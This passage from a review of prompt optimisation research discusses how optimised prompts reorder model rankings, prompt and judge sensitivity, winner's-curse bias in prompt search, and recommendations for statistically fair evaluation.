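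The size of that gain is doubtful. The GPQA scores imply a test set of only 90 questions. The standard prompts also did surprisingly badly on problems from MATH-500, where none scored above 34%, although the smaller and older Qwen3-14B scored 72% with no cue in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Answers may often have been cut off or misread, in which case a strange prompt could score higher just by making them shorter. On the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, gibberish scored 29.3% and the best standard prompt 36.7%. Readable irrelevant prompts also generally transferred poorly to other models and tasks. Qwen could write the gibberish, but Batorski and colleagues note that their search needs labelled data to score the candidates.

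## Five models ranked again: prompt optimisation in evaluation

Most benchmarks give every model the same prompt and rank the models by score. But a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, and a company building a product usually tunes the prompt to its chosen model. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a ranking changes when each model gets a prompt optimised for it.

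Researchers from SAP and Stanford scored five models on eight datasets. Three are public: maths problems from GSM8K, elementary science questions from OpenbookQA and exam questions from five MMLU subjects. The other five come from SAP's own work and include sorting requests to a digital assistant, answering questions about product documentation and extracting data from delivery notes.

They then optimised the prompt separately for each model and scored the models again. On all eight datasets they used TextGrad, which rewrites instructions in response to written criticism, here from GPT-4o. On the public datasets they also ran MIPRO, which prepares several instructions and several sets of worked examples, then tries combinations, using the scores so far to predict which to test next. They chose MIPRO's "light" setting, with at most 200 training and 300 validation questions.

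### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. For every pair of models, check whether the same model is ahead in both rankings. If C pairs keep their order and D pairs reverse it, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(T-t_1)(T-t_2)}}$$

where T is the total number of pairs, and t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings. Tau is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it reverses completely, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

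The next table gives accuracy on GSM8K before and after TextGrad. The paper doesn't name the models, but D is an open model with 8 billion parameters and E is one with 123 billion.

| Model | Original prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| B | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| C | 80.7% | 85.7% |
| D | 81.3% | 93.0% |
| E | 81.3% | 88.7% |

Of the ten pairs of models, five keep their order, four reverse it, and one (D and E) is tied in the first column, so tau is (5 − 4)/√(9 × 10) ≈ 0.11. Model D moves from a tie for third place to first.

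| Dataset | Test questions | Tau after TextGrad |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 0.11 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | −0.11 |
| MMLU, five subjects | 833 | 0.40 |
| Assistant requests | 158 | 0.95 |
| Product documentation | 61 | 0.53 |
| Consultancy questions | 74 | −0.40 |
| Database queries | 56 | 0.00 |
| Delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 |

The mean is 0.23, which would correspond to about 62% of pairs keeping their order if there were no ties. MIPRO's mean over the three public datasets is 0.36. Sadjoli and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing a model for an application should optimise prompts before comparing models.

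### How much of the new order is chance?

The GSM8K result is less dramatic than it looks, because the five original scores lie within 4.3 points of one another. With 300 questions, each score has a standard deviation of about two points from chance alone. Testing the same models with the same prompt on 300 new questions would probably reorder some of the models too. The study includes no such control, so we can't tell how far tau would fall below 1 without any optimisation.

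Tau is also noisy with only five models. If optimisation had ordered them at random, tau would have a standard deviation of 0.41 on each dataset and about 0.14 when averaged over all eight. The observed mean is only about 1.6 times this smaller standard deviation above zero, so we can't tell from these datasets whether the original ranking predicts the optimised one weakly or hardly at all.

Two of the eight values are doubtful for other reasons. The database test consists of all 56 available examples, including those the search used. For MMLU, the published table of scores repeats GSM8K's figures in three of its four columns, so readers can't check the tau of 0.40.

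The study ran each search once, so another run might have found a better prompt for some models and a worse one for others. On the consultancy questions, Model C fell from first place to last as its score dropped from 68.2% to 64.9%. TextGrad accepts a revision only if it scores higher on the validation questions, so any gain C made there did not carry over to the test. All five models date from 2024 and none is a reasoning model, so it is uncertain whether current models would change places as much.

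### Gains from answer format

Some of the largest changes came from the format of the answers. The GSM8K scoring program takes the last whole number in a response as the answer. In one problem, Model D correctly worked out that 91 trees were left, but its last sentence gave the total as 91 trees "after 10 years", so the program read the answer as 10. The optimised prompt instructed the model to highlight the final answer at the end, and the program then scored the same solution as correct. On the delivery notes, Model B's score rose from 24.6% to 73.1%. In the paper's example, Model B had returned empty values with the original prompt.

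Optimisation could also break the format. MIPRO's prompt for Model E on MMLU did not make clear that the worked examples were only examples, so the model answered those questions too. The scoring program took the first answer it found, which was the answer to an example.

Adding one sentence about the format to the prompt might have fixed most of these problems for every model. The original ranking partly measured how well a shared prompt happened to get each model to answer in the format the scoring program expected, and the new ranking partly measured how well TextGrad fixed the mismatches.

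### How sensitive are models to wording?

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, produced the best-known evidence that small changes to a prompt can affect a model's accuracy. They kept the words and worked examples the same and changed only formatting, such as capital letters, the punctuation after a label, or whether options had letters or numbers. Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the best and worst formats differed by a median of 7.5 accuracy points and by as much as 76 points on Llama 2 13B.

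Formatting could change which model looked better. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least two points in another format. A format that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another, so no single format was fair to all of them.

These experiments used older models, and the scoring may have exaggerated the effect. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities a model gave to the permitted answers. When they instead checked whether the response began with the correct answer, the differences were larger, but that method is also strict about format.

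*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the sensitivity comes from scoring. The study gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt on six benchmarks. It scored most of the answers with both the conventional automatic method for each benchmark and a language model. The language model received the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the response meant the same thing as the correct answer.

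On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, conventional scoring used the probabilities of the options. Gemma 2 9B's score then ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between different prompts' rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

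A judge isn't always necessary. For the MATH problems, the conventional program could recognise equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both. On GPQA Diamond's expert science questions, using the judge raised the correlation for the same four models only from 0.15 to 0.50, and much of the instability remained despite the better scoring.

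Average scores can stay stable across prompts even when many individual answers change. People checked the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. On 73% of the questions, a model was either always right or always wrong. On GPQA Diamond only 52% were this consistent, so the choice of prompt affected whether the answer was right on nearly half of the questions. Hua and colleagues treat the 73% as evidence of stability, which it is for average scores, but it is less reassuring to a user who asks one question with one prompt.

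### The judge has a prompt too

When a model is the judge, its verdicts may depend on how its instructions are worded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 25 judge models from six providers on 880 items. For example, the judges had to decide whether a statement was "factually correct" under one prompt and whether it was "accurate" under another.

A model may also give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers therefore gave each judge both wordings twice, and subtracted its agreement across wordings from its agreement with itself on the same wording. If a hypothetical judge repeats its verdict 97% of the time with the same wording and 92% of the time with different wordings, rewording lowers agreement by five percentage points. The researchers did not interpret the result when a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, because rewording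 then has less room to lower its agreement, which can make the judge seem more stable than it is.

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the reduction exceeded the researchers' threshold for practical importance. The effect was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, where it was roughly three times as large as on the next most sensitive task. Within one family of models, size did not predict stability.

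This is some of the newest evidence that wording still matters, but it concerns models that judge answers rather than solve problems. It also doesn't overturn the result on ARC-Challenge, because deciding whether two answers match is easier than rating coherence, and Hua and colleagues got nearly the same scores with GPT-4o mini and Gemini as judges. Bellibatlu and colleagues also cite Romanou and colleagues, who attribute up to half of the variation in a model's performance to changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. So better scoring removes only some of the reported sensitivity.

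### The best of 50 equal prompts

The winning prompt's score in a search is partly due to luck, and that part grows with the number of prompts tested. Suppose 50 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and we test each on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the highest of 50 is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the winner would appear about 10 points better than it is. The next table gives the average overestimate in percentage points for other cases.

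| Equally good prompts tested | 50 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 50 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 15 | 7 |

These figures assume that the prompts' errors are independent. In a real search, the prompts share the same questions, so luck can separate two prompts only on questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If c is the share of such questions for a typical pair and n is the number of questions, the overestimate for 50 prompts is about

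$$2.25\sqrt{\frac{c}{2n}}$$

Independent prompts with 70% accuracy would disagree in this way on 42% of questions, which gives the earlier overestimate of 10 points. Testing every prompt on the same questions reduces the overestimate to about 8 points if c is 25% and about 6 if c is 14%.

A separate test set removes this bias from the final score, but the search may still have rejected a better prompt for one that scored well by chance. When models are compared, one may move up the ranking only because its search chose a better prompt.

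### Repaired and broken answers

Mitra and Mahmud recorded which test answers changed after optimisation, so their study shows how often different prompts lead to different outcomes. In five of the nine combinations of task and model, the number of changed outcomes was at least five times the net change, and two of those five had a net loss.

The table shows six of the nine. In the hearsay task, the model decides whether a statement counts as hearsay under US rules of evidence. The last column comes from an exact McNemar test, which calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each changed answer had an equal chance of being repaired or broken.

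| Task and target model | Repaired | Broken | Net change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 10 | 0 | +10 | 0.002 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 12 | 2 | +10 | 0.01 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o mini | 31 | 23 | +8 | 0.34 |
| IFBench, GPT-4o mini | 6 | 4 | +2 | 0.75 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 7 | 6 | +1 | 1.00 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o mini | 8 | 9 | −1 | 1.00 |

For PUPA, the p-value is the chance that ten coin flips all land the same way, 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.002. Only the top two rows have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, and none of the three combinations left out of the table would meet it. MMLU's net gain of eight answers is much weaker evidence than the gains of ten because it comes from 54 changes in both directions.

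Random variation in the model's output explains few of these changes. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on 42 IFBench questions, one outcome differed. An optimised prompt changed ten outcomes for the same model and questions. The revisions altered the model's behaviour, but often without improving it overall.

The hearsay task also shows that a small validation set can be misleading. With GPT-4.1 Mini, accuracy on the 25 validation questions rose from 76% to 96%, but the number of correct answers on the 49 test questions rose by only one.

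In an experiment on the hearsay task, telling the optimiser which answers it had repaired and broken reduced the average number of training outcomes that changed per round from 5.2 to 3.1. Test accuracy fell by more than five points with or without this information, so breaking fewer answers in training did not produce a better prompt.

### When prompts are too similar to tell apart

A search can succeed only if some prompts are better than others and the scores are precise enough to identify them. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, separated these two conditions mathematically. Suppose we test N prompts on one question and sample M responses with each. If p is a prompt's true success rate and a bar means the average over the N prompts, the expected variance of the measured success rates is

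$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{M}\;+\;\overline{(p-\bar p)^2}$$

The first term comes from chance in the responses, and the second from real differences between the prompts. If two prompts have true rates of 0.6 and 0.7 and each gets 16 responses, the chance term is 0.0070 and the real term is 0.0025, so the worse prompt will often score higher. With 128 responses each, the chance term falls to 0.0009 and the better prompt usually scores higher.

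More responses always reduce the chance term, but more questions may also shrink the real differences between prompts. Suppose prompt A solves one question 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, while prompt B does the reverse. The prompts differ by 40 percentage points on each question, but both average 60%, so a search that uses the average has no real difference to select on.

Gao and colleagues found this pattern in AIME's competition problems, where different questions favoured different prompts. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, a prompt that helped with one question tended to help with others. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write prompts for a fixed copy of itself, using reinforcement learning with the copy's accuracy as the reward. This raised accuracy on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.5%, but made almost no difference with all 30 problems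 from AIME 2024.

Their method, p1, instead trains on the few questions where the choice of prompt makes the most difference. The table gives percentage accuracy on later competitions. HMMT is another mathematics tournament.

| Questions used in the search | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 47.0 | 54.4 | 40.7 |
| All 30 | 47.2 | 54.6 | 40.3 |
| Best pair | 54.0 | 62.2 | 45.4 |
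| Second pair | 50.1 | 57.2 | 42.3 |
| One question from the best pair | 47.8 | 55.2 | 41.3 |

With the 30 problems split between training and validation, GEPA barely changed accuracy. Its prompt contained advice on a particular kind of geometry problem, whereas p1's best prompt told the model to write out all its thoughts, including doubts and dead ends.

Surprisingly, two questions could be enough, but the result may depend on finding the right two. The researchers tried five subsets on this model, and the two pairs differed by four points on AIME 2025. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair gained only 1.3 points on that test. On IFBench, where the same prompts tend to do well on most questions, using fewer questions made the results worse. Searching with a single question gave 35.4%, hardly better than no search.

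### Which gains carry over?

p1's best prompt also helped Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model in the same family, much as GEPA's prompts from Qwen3 8B had helped GPT-4.1 Mini. Many of the prompts found by AutoPrompt and APE, by contrast, had lost accuracy on other models.

Moving to a different kind of task is harder, because even sensible advice can do harm. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) examines 2,095 revisions that MIPRO made with five models on 11 benchmarks, and records what each revision changed and how accuracy changed with it.

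The optimiser had not chosen its edits at random. For example, it might have added reminders mainly to prompts that were already failing, which would make reminders look harmful. Gong and Wen therefore weighted the revisions to balance differences that existed before each edit, including the prompt's length, its room for improvement and the model. Four associations remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

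| Change to the prompt | Type of task | Associated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders such as "make sure to" | Maths | −10.3 points |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |
| More redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential | −6.0 points |
| More encouragement to monitor reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 points |

The sequential tasks involve carrying out steps in order, such as joining the last letters of several words. The result for brief answers is plausible, since a model that writes less may skip reasoning it needs.

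The other results need more caution. Most of the loss on maths came from one dataset, MultiArith, where reminders were associated with a fall of 27.7 points before adjustment. On GSM8K the fall was 1.9 points, based on only 14 revisions with reminders. Models already scored about 97% on these maths tasks, so a revision could lower scores far more than it could raise them. GPT-4o rated how much irrelevant information each prompt contained, but the paper's simpler substitute, a word count, gave the opposite result. On sequential tasks, longer prompts were associated with a gain of 9.7 points.

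Weighting also can't account for everything that influenced the optimiser, and one revision often changed several things at once. The analysis therefore suggests edits worth testing separately. It doesn't directly test whether a prompt optimised for one task works on another.

### Examples, optimisation and a plain prompt

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared a plain prompt, the simplest alternative to an optimised one, with several other approaches on six datasets covering maths, logic, common sense and factual questions. GPT-4o mini answered the same 200 test questions per dataset under every approach. All the methods except the plain prompt could draw on 100, 200 or 300 additional labelled questions, and the table gives the range over those three sizes.

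| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 74.5% |
| Optimised prompt | 74.0–74.3% |
| Five similar examples, chosen for each question | 75.8–78.3% |
| 100 to 300 fixed examples | 76.9–77.8% |

Prompts optimised with a method modelled on PE2 did no better on average than the plain prompt. Giving the optimiser more labelled questions made little difference, but using some of the same questions as worked examples raised accuracy by one to four points. The best approach varied between datasets. On BoolQ, which supplies a passage containing the answer, the plain prompt did best.

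Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best methods on any dataset they tested. They did not test the larger gaps, such as the 11.5 points between the plain prompt and the best approach on maths, so their result doesn't show that all the methods were equally good.

The setup also left the optimiser little room to improve the prompts. GPT-4o mini wrote its own revisions, and the search stopped after three rounds. At least some of the prompts required an answer with no explanation, and revisions had to preserve the output format, so the search could not freely add written reasoning. The result supports trying worked examples first when labelled questions are available, but a longer search with a stronger optimiser might do better.

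### Testing an optimised prompt

The test questions should not be used in the search, and there should be enough of them to detect the expected gain. If two prompts give different outcomes on 20% of n questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.2/n). A three-point gain is twice its standard error only with about 900 questions. With 49 questions, as in the hearsay task, that gain would be one or two answers. Reporting how many answers changed from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong, allows a paired test and requires no extra model runs.

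Researchers should repeat the whole search several times with different random choices. Running the final prompt again shows how much the model's answers vary, but not whether another search would find an equally good prompt. When ranking models, researchers should also include a control in which the models keep their original prompt and answer new questions, because otherwise they can't tell how much of a low tau comes from optimisation.

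Methods being compared should get the same labelled questions and the same number of answers from the target model. If one method tests 50 prompts and keeps the best, the alternative should also get 50 attempts. A fair comparison also has to report the cost of calls to the optimiser and the optimiser's size, because a large optimiser has knowledge that a small target model may lack.

Finally, the baseline should be a plain prompt that states the task and exactly how to write the answer. If labelled questions are available, a second baseline should add a few as worked examples. A fair test of Model D's 12-point gain on GSM8K would start from a prompt that already included the instruction to put the answer last.
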